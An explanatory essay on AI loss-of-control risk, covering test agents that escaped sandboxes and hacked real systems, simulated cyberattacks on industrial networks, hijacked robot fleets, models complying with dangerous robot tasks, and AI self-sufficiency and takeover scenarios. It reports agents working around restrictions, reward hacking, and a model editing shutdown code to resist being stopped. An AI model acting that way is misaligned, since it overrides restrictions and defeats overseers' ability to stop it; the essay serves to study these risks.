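Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. So did the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI explains that it had run seven models 122 times on simulated networks, and some of its agents acted on the real internet instead. CyberScoop quotes AISI as describing "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had created there. According to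 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, human judgement prevented the most serious action the agents attempted, which no automatic control would have prevented.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published by Anthropic in October, describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

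These cases suggest that the Hugging Face intrusion was more than one company's bad luck. But they also shared conditions that a water utility could avoid. Most of the agents were taking tests, often of hacking, and several had weaker safeguards than the public versions.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagrees with the many people who called the agents "rogue", which suggests they had broken away to pursue their own aims. He told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. He also called the sandboxes' security "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considers the Hugging Face hack a case of negligence. Public Digital (2026), a consultancy, says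 much the same of AISI's incident, noting that AISI had deliberately switched off the model's safety filters and given it open internet access.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. Its training sometimes rewarded cheating, as when an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from training in which it allowed agents to cooperate. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that ordinary care would have made the incident much less likely.

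But the agents did what they were "trained to do" only in the sense that their training had strengthened that behavior. It was not what OpenAI wanted, so Misra has explained how the misalignment arose without showing that there was none. The charge of lax security is also only partly right. The sandbox failed to contain the agents, but OpenAI had tested it beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

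Others regard the incident as an early sign of loss of control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and Amodei cited it in September when he warned that AI agents might take over the internet. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI asked her and her colleagues at the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, which matter most to the charge of negligence. The public account of those warnings depends largely on OpenAI.

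An incident can involve both negligence and loss of control. OpenAI had lost control under the broad European definition, because it couldn't reliably direct its agents, but not under the strict definition, because it had a clear way to stop them and eventually used it. Blaming negligence would be reassuring if the organisations that run power and water were reliably more careful than OpenAI. Some are, and a grid operator would hardly run an untested hacking agent on its network. But many small utilities have nobody on duty who could recognise what OpenAI's staff overlooked.

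### Tests on a simulated industrial plant

AISI has tested AI agents on at least one simulated industrial control system, "Cooling Tower", which an attacker must complete seven steps to finish. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none came close to finishing. Within months, a newer model succeeded, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

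| Simulated network | Model, with month of AISI's report in 2026 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a company with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
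| | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an "enterprise network", meaning the computers of an ordinary company, not a power plant as its name might suggest. It was a much harder test than The Last Ones because AISI had reviewed its security and hadn't deliberately left a way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

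The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company, or what would happen if defenders used equally capable AI.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and then found models that exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time.

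For physical systems, Cooling Tower is the more relevant test, and its result is weaker. Three successes in ten show that an AI agent can carry out an attack on industrial controls from start to finish. But the tests measure only whether an AI can get in and do damage, not whether it could keep people out. A simulated plant has no operator to hear a pump sounding wrong and no engineer to drive out and close a breaker, which is how Ukraine got its power back.

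### Weapons that attack infrastructure on purpose

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). In these campaigns, people are using AI to attack other people. The attackers still control their AI, even though a town whose pumps stop working has lost control of the pumps.

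A weapon could combine the two dangers. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect governments to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They argue that researchers who worry about superintelligence have overlooked this more concrete threat, and seldom explain how superintelligence would cause large-scale damage. The agents would probably target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives a government power over its enemies. A weaker country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership.

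Dubber and Lazar think that rivalry would push governments to use these agents before testing them fully. If one escaped control, it could copy itself across many computers and keep attacking the kinds of systems its makers had chosen. A version that retaliates automatically is especially worrying because, to be useful, it would have to keep working after losing contact with its government, which would also make it hard to call back.

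Their technical argument has since become stronger. In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought the main obstacle was combining separate abilities into one reliable system. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra did much of that on Zero Energy.

Dubber and Lazar's claim that the damage would be catastrophic is less well supported. A software agent needs no fuel or ammunition, but it does need computers, which their owners can disconnect and rebuild, as Hugging Face did. Getting into a grid's controls also isn't enough to cause a long blackout if crews can restore power by hand. Dubber and Lazar accept that such backups are important, and want governments to pay for manual and other non-digital ones as well as for defences against hostile AI.

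They worry much less about physical autonomous weapons, because these soon run out of supplies, and they compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. This argument is persuasive for one machine or a few, as long as people still control the supplies.

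## What would millions of robots add to the danger?

AI-controlled machines are becoming common in streets, warehouses and homes, and a large number of them could fail or turn hostile together. That could do more harm than a single rogue robot, which Dubber and Lazar argue may be no worse than an industrial accident.

Factories have traditionally protected people from robots by keeping the two apart. An industrial arm repeats a fixed program inside a cage, so engineers know everywhere it can reach. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Fazl Barez (2026), an AI safety researcher at Oxford, explains why this no longer works for a robot that plans its own movements in somebody's kitchen. He points out that tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Developers therefore can't usefully ban the movement outright, the way they can ban a chatbot from explaining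 how to build a bomb.

### One software update from hostile control

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the most detailed analysis of this threat in September 2025. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including self-driving cars, drones and household robots as well as humanoids, may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The owner buys a harmless machine, and someone else later gains control of its software. Vermeer and colleagues compare the hijacked robot to an insider because it is already in the home, office or port.

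They sort the possible results by who has hijacked the robots and how much harm follows:

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |
| An organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
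| One person | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

In their worst example, hijacked vehicles, drones and robots attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The attack endangers the million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of US container shipping. Repairs might also be slow, because by then robots could have replaced many of the people who know how to do them.

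Every attacker in the table is human. Vermeer and colleagues mention misaligned AI in their text as another possible attacker, but most of their case would hold even if no AI system ever sought power. They do assume that the attacker has artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and they note that experts disagree about when it will exist. They give no probabilities, so the table is a list of concerns, not a forecast. The empty cell is also a little odd, because if AI can hijack and coordinate thousands of robots for a government, it isn't obvious why it couldn't do the same for one person.

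Vermeer and colleagues at RAND think the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. The difficulty is that the abilities that make robots useful are largely the same ones that make them dangerous. For example, a robot that can lift a patient out of bed is strong enough to injure one.

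### How a whole fleet fails together

If forty hospital robots run the same model, a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse any other that meets it. Human porters have more varied histories, so an instruction that fools one may not fool the next. The robots also take updates from the same company, so a bad update reaches all of them, whether it comes from an engineer's mistake or from an intruder.

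Someone might then have to repair each robot in person, as happened with the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the laboratory Convergent Robotics to study the safety of physical AI, stress this problem in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company can shut down a chatbot on its own computers in minutes, but to shut down a fleet of robots, it might have to send people to many warehouses, hospitals and private homes.

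In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. It could give an intruder full control of a robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots nearby without human help. Makris and Finisterre were reporting a vulnerability, not an attack, and Unitree said within days that it had fixed most of the problems. But a flaw in one company's robots could affect a large share of new humanoids, because Unitree and one rival, Agibot, account for about three-quarters of shipments, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

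A fleet can also fail without an intruder. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, some of them at junctions, and the company suspended its service until the next day. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo later said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind.

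An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 taxis share ten remote workers, who can each answer 120 requests an hour. On a normal day each taxi asks for help once every two hours, so the workers get 500 requests an hour and can handle 1,200. Then the lights fail, and each taxi needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. The workers can still release 1,200 taxis an hour, but each one drives for only 20 minutes before it stops again, so only about 400 are moving at any moment. The other 600 are stopped in the road, each for an average of half an hour. Keeping all the taxis moving would take 25 workers, although five are enough on a normal day. A company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to do without the other 20, the same reason the port had for dismissing its backup crew.

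Stopping is usually the safest response when one car's software can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of cars stopping together can block a fire engine. The protective switches in the 2003 blackout had the same weakness. The San Francisco incident was an accident rather than a loss of control under the strict definition, because people cleared the cars within a day. It is still good evidence that a company can have enough human supervisors to handle separate faults but far too few to handle a fault that affects many machines at once.

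### Legs, hands and an onboard computer

RAND's worst cases involve robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer able to run AGI. Vermeer and colleagues write that a hacked humanoid could do far more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner.

The pumping station example shows why it matters for a robot to have both legs and hands. Suppose an engineer has cut the power at the breaker to stop a misbehaving agent. A delivery robot on wheels could get to the building but couldn't open the door. A factory arm could switch the breaker back on, but it can't travel to the station. A robot with both legs and hands could walk in, restore the power and stand in the engineer's way. It might also plug in other robots when their batteries ran low.

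How long a robot could stay out of human control depends partly on where its model runs. If the model runs in a distant data centre, staff can stop the robot by cutting its connection. If the model runs inside the robot, the robot can continue until its battery is empty or someone physically disables it. But a permanent link for control and updates is itself a security risk, as Alt and colleagues note, because an intruder may be able to use it.

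Few of today's robots can move around and also have hands. The table's counts come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), both by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. The last two columns are rough generalisations.

| Kind of robot | Number | Moves around? | Can handle objects? |
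|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use in 2025 | Rarely | Yes |
| Consumer robots, such as vacuum cleaners | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Yes, usually on one floor | Rarely |
| Professional service robots, such as warehouse carriers | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Usually | Rarely |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Yes | Usually |

The number of humanoid robots is rising quickly, though nobody knows exactly how quickly. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier. Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 to more than 40,000, and the highest, in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), covers China alone. The figures conflict, probably because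 the counts use different definitions of a humanoid. IFR's count for 2025 leaves out anything shorter than 140 centimetres.

The counts show that Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. Their share of shipments was above 97% (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). RAND warned in 2025 that American dependence on Chinese robots would add to the danger because the Chinese government might use them for spying or sabotage. Buyers in any country face a similar problem if a foreign company can change what their robots do.

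### Which of the risks are new?

Alt and colleagues argue that robots inherit the risks of the language models inside them and add others. The inherited risks include users who persuade a model to break its safety rules, models that pursue something their developers didn't intend, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Another familiar risk is that competition pushes companies and countries to release products too early.

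The first added danger on their list is irreversible harm, including harm that comes some time after the robot acts, such as when it hands a knife to a toddler. They say that existing robot safety standards cover only the immediate harm from an impact. Robots might also tamper with their own bodies and remove safety devices. They might build more robots too, though that depends on how far industry could run without people.

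Millions of robots would also add a physical form of gradual disempowerment. Once machines do most of the work in a place, people redesign it around the machines, as has already happened in some warehouses and ports. The port from the earlier example could train new crane drivers in a year or so, but not if it had also removed the cabs, walkways and lighting. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for decades to change back.

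They also expect robots to concentrate power. Fleets need factories and repair networks that only very large companies can afford, and an automated army would let a few leaders attempt a coup without persuading thousands of soldiers.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. Software can also do permanent harm, and Kulveit and colleagues had already discussed armies that can't refuse orders. The clearest difference is in how the systems can be made safe. Most current methods for testing and correcting AI rely on language, and a stream of motor commands is much harder for a person to check than a paragraph of text. Self-driving cars are only a partial model for robot safety, because they stay safe largely by not touching things, while a robot that cooks or nurses has to touch things all day.

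Alt and colleagues suspect that a model needs experience of the physical world to become good at acting in it, and that capable robots will therefore need their own kinds of models and safety methods. They say that strong evidence to the contrary would change their minds about the safety methods. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra came first on RoboDojo, a simulated test of robot skills, ahead of 40 systems designed for robots. This isn't quite the evidence Alt and colleagues asked for, because GPT-6 Astra had learned from images as well as text.

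### Language models in control of robot arms

If general-purpose models are going to run robots, it matters whether the safety training they received as chatbots still works. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested this by giving seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver into a toaster. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the method of control.

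Six of the models then controlled a real robot. They refused 18% of 612 trials in which they chose where the grippers should go. Three of them also refused 41% of 252 trials in which they set the angle of each joint. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none of its trials on the robot.

The models sometimes failed to recognise an object, but that doesn't fully explain the mistake, because telling them what the objects were made no difference in simulation. They complied with the burner request in 174 real trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models had raised these dangers in text. No model refused the toaster request in 120 real trials with gripper control. Six models from three companies all made the same mistake, so buying robots from several suppliers may not prevent fleet-wide failure.

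The study used only one wording for each request, and the samples were small. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results, but they come from tests with four of the same requests and the same type of robot, so they are hardly a separate confirmation.

A second study, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), used eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction was harmless in itself but the scene hid a danger. In one, a family member asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same information in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and recorded 11,480 runs. The models acted unsafely in 14% of the hazardous runs in chat and 47% with the arm. They chose to put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when they gave a single answer, and in 69 of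 120 when they controlled the robot step by step.

In 73% of the unsafe runs, the models flagged the danger before going ahead. They also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% unsafe in chat to 80% with the arm. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI never exceeded 10%. This conflicts with the other study, in which every model was closed and refused less when it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Alt let the robots speak to the operator and look up what a container held, which may have helped them act safely. Even if closed models are safer, a manufacturer that wants to run a model inside the robot will often choose an open-weight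 one, because it can install a copy.

In both studies, the robots followed people's instructions too readily. People hadn't lost control, but such robots would be very useful to an intruder. Barez and his colleagues used text alone to get AI-controlled robots to plan hazardous acts. A commercial robot dog identified crowds as places for a bomb, even though the systems had rejected plainly malicious commands.

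Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether a robot would let itself be stopped. In its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model had to patrol a room using a robot dog, and a red button in the room would shut the dog down. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code behind it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the real robot was any safer than the simulated one. In simulation, telling the model to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

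It is unclear why models do this. According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, researchers at Google DeepMind replied to Palisade's earlier, purely virtual tests that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than any wish to survive. But ambiguity can't fully explain the behavior, because Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. Models also differed widely, and small changes in wording had large effects, which doesn't look much like a settled drive for self-preservation.

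For a person standing next to the robot, the model's motive matters less than whether the shutdown button works. Palisade's button could fail because it worked through software that the model could edit. A switch that disconnected the battery would not have had that weakness.

### Too few, too weak and soon out of power?

The obvious objection to RAND is that today's robots couldn't carry out an insurgency. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, about one for every 90,000 people on Earth. Many of those sold in 2025 did no productive work, and carmakers were trying out fewer than 100 per factory. According to IFR, humanoids often still need a person to operate them remotely. Unitree's popular G1 runs for about two hours on a charge.

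The robots aren't very skilled either, so an army of them is not an immediate threat to the port of Los Angeles. GPT-6 Astra came first on RoboDojo but succeeded in only 22% of its attempts, and in 4% of those that required precision. Leet and colleagues report that it also took several unsafe actions on real equipment, which damaged the hardware and eventually stopped the tests.

This rules out the most dramatic column in RAND's table for now, at least where it depends on humanoids, but it is less convincing about the next few years. On the same simulated robots, the earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts, so better software alone raised the success rate about 25-fold. The fastest humanoid in a Beijing half-marathon took more than two and a half hours in 2025 and 50 minutes and 26 seconds in 2026, although Barez notes that it ran in its own lane on a pre-mapped course with a support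 crew behind it. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoids for 2030.

RAND's phrase about a software update therefore applies to a robot's skills but not its hardware. An update can teach a robot overnight to open a door, but it can't give the robot stronger motors, better fingers or a bigger battery. Estimates of what the robots sold this year could do in hostile hands in 2030 should assume much better software in the same bodies.

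The objection doesn't answer RAND's concern about fleet-wide failure, which requires neither humanoids nor AGI. Driverless taxis, for example, blocked streets in San Francisco without anyone attacking them. Vermeer and colleagues also argue that it is easier and cheaper to change how robots work before there are many of them. If they are right, the small number of humanoids in 2026 is a reason to settle questions such as who can send them updates and how a bystander can switch one off while a manufacturer could still recall every robot it has sold.

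## Could AI-run industry maintain itself and grow without people?

An AI that took over every robot in the world today would still need people to keep its computers running. People fuel the power stations, replace failed transformers and run the factories that make chips, and robots do very little of this work without human help. Butler thought machines would depend on humans until they could reproduce without help. Researchers have begun to estimate when AI-run industry might be able to do that, and how fast it could grow afterwards.

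### What dependence on people prevents

An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose its electricity. Even a hostile AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive while it needed them.

People could lose control even while AI systems still depended on their work. Kings depended on farmers who vastly outnumbered them, and many still ruled for decades because the farmers couldn't easily act together. People would have similar trouble withholding their work from an AI. For example, engineers who maintain a substation that supplies both a data centre and the local hospital can't easily strike against the data centre without harming the hospital. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical jobs.

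In January 2026, Cotra proposed a definition of when this dependence ends. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems and the industry that supports them could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. She considers this a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that some people say AGI has already arrived. It also bears directly on the worst outcomes, because an AI that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

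### From quartz to a working computer

An AI could at first make more copies of itself by improving its software, so that more of them fit on the same chips. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually. After that the AI would need more hardware, and with no people left, robots would have to do all the work:

1. Mine very pure quartz from specialised mines.
2. Turn it into wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which chips are made.
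3. Etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print tiny patterns using light.
4. Construct buildings to hold the chips.
5. Build new power sources to run them.
6. Repair all of this as it wears out, including the robots.

The list of things robots would have to make is longer than it looks, because each item has its own suppliers. The most advanced lithography machines, for example, contain more than 100,000 parts. Robots would have to make each part, the tools used to make it and the lorries that deliver it.

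Some of these links would fail much sooner than others. A large electricity grid would probably collapse within days if nobody ran it, but chips can last for years. If 5% of an AI's chips failed every year and nothing replaced them, about half would still be working after 13 years. An AI with its own reliable power supply might therefore have about a decade to start making chips. Cotra notes that over longer periods it would also have to find new raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect itself against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

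Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. If companies had an AI that could operate every machine in this chain but still used human crews to maintain power plants, and those crews died, the AI might not build enough robots to replace them in time. Cotra thinks that once AI can do every job in its own production, companies will race to use it because it will be faster and cheaper, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by at most a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist by about 2031 and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036.

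### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how much AI still depends on the few people who remain. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, she divides this period using three thresholds, each based on what would happen to an industry's output if its people, or its AI, suddenly disappeared.

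A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something without people, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner can only hold a strong program back. With invented figures, the thresholds might look like this:

| Stage | Output with people and AI | Output without people | Output without AI |
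|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 3 | 45 |
| Parity | 100 | 31 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

The losses in a row don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. Modern farming, for example, would lose most of its output without machinery and all of it without people. Every major industry has always been in the first row.

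Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. In April 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would reach it within a couple of years. She guessed that parity would take about two more years and supremacy another year after that, around 2031. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a slightly less than 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

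AI production would come later. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that can learn new skills, such as operating robots or making semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. Production adequacy would then mainly require installing this AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Production adequacy is roughly the same as bare self-sufficiency, so her estimate of early 2036 for self-sufficiency applies to it too. She thinks that by the time of supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems that wanted to take over the world could do so trivially.

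### Ten years or fifty?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks installing the AI and building the machines would be the slow part. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026), he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

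Lee's main evidence is how slowly other robots have spread. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, so he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless cars were also delayed. Their software handled about 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

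Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has made a related argument, which he and Cotra discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to test some products in the real world to find failures and learn from them. Collecting this data takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Cotra replies that humanoid robots already exist but are mostly useless because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make them useful very quickly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies aren't good enough either. The RoboDojo tests partly support both views. Better software made the same simulated robots far more successful, which favours Cotra, but even the best model nearly always failed at tasks that required precision.

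### Why hands are difficult

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that software trained in the usual way won't solve this problem. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, he writes, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she kept fumbling and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

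Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways of recording them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Companies such as Tesla and Figure try to train humanoids largely on video of people working, which leaves out what their hands feel. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, but he has also spent decades building humanoids.

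Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), takes nearly the opposite view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder points out that people with split-hook artificial hands, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. If a human brain can do this much with such crude hands, a sufficiently capable AI might too. However, a person with a hook still feels its movements through the arm and shoulder, which is more touch than many robots have.

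Brooks mainly criticises the plan to put humanoids into workplaces designed for people, which a robot economy wouldn't have to keep. Brooks also warns that a full-size humanoid is dangerous to stand near, because a robot twice as tall carries at least eight times the energy when it falls, but this wouldn't matter in a factory with no people. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms, so the robots don't have to grip them. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Touch is therefore a less serious obstacle to self-sufficiency than to selling household robots. Redesigning the world's machines would still take a long time, which accounts for some of Lee's 50 years.

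### Repairs, know-how and the last 1% of the work

Lee worries at least as much about repairs. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger by itself.

Robots can keep themselves going only if each does more work between breakdowns than it takes to repair it. Suppose a robot works for seven days before it breaks, and fixing it takes two days of work by other robots. About 29% of all robot work then goes on repairs, which is wasteful but sustainable. If the repair takes eight days of work, the robots will eventually all break down. Making more robots helps with most labour shortages, but it would not prevent this one because each new robot would also need more repair work than it could do.

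Know-how is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers first that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating chip production is so profitable, and second that future AI will be much better at working things out from textbooks, experiments and its own mistakes. Her first answer is strongest for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply. It is weaker for the thousands of less profitable firms that supply them, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out. Cotra relies on general-purpose robots for these suppliers. She expects the robots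 to learn many physical jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays and computer code from the same broad training.

Lee's thought experiment also assumes that the experts vanish without warning. A hostile AI could choose when to act, so it could first spend years working beside the experts and recording what they did.

Companies might also have no reason to automate the last few tasks. Lee expects that for most jobs it will be cheapest to have a specialised robot do 95–99% of the work and a person do the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or unloading a driverless lorry. As long as people do the last 1% cheaply, the profit motive that Cotra relies on could lead companies to automate 99% of the work and no more. Self-sufficient AI might then be possible for decades without anyone building it.

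If an AI managing a company kept paying to replace people with robots in jobs that people did more cheaply, that could be a warning sign, and the company's owners should ask why. Cotra suggests watching for something similar, since an AI trying to take over would probably try to make itself more self-sufficient.

### How many people would an AI still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. No actual count exists, and she would like researchers to map the whole chain of work, count the people it needs and track the number over time.

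Lee and Cotra agree that an AI could run a society through human workers well before robots could replace them. The workers would wear cameras and get instructions from the AI through earpieces, so they would need no special training. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers AI-run industry would need. Cotra wondered whether a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are so spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile and can't also work on telephone poles in another country.

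The number of workers an AI needs matters because people can refuse to help. An AI that needs ten million workers needs the cooperation of something like a country, and many of those workers would have to help knowingly or be deceived for years. If it needs only a thousand, it could bribe or threaten them, or find a thousand who were on its side. The danger therefore grows well before the number reaches zero, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones, at which AI still needs some people, will probably matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

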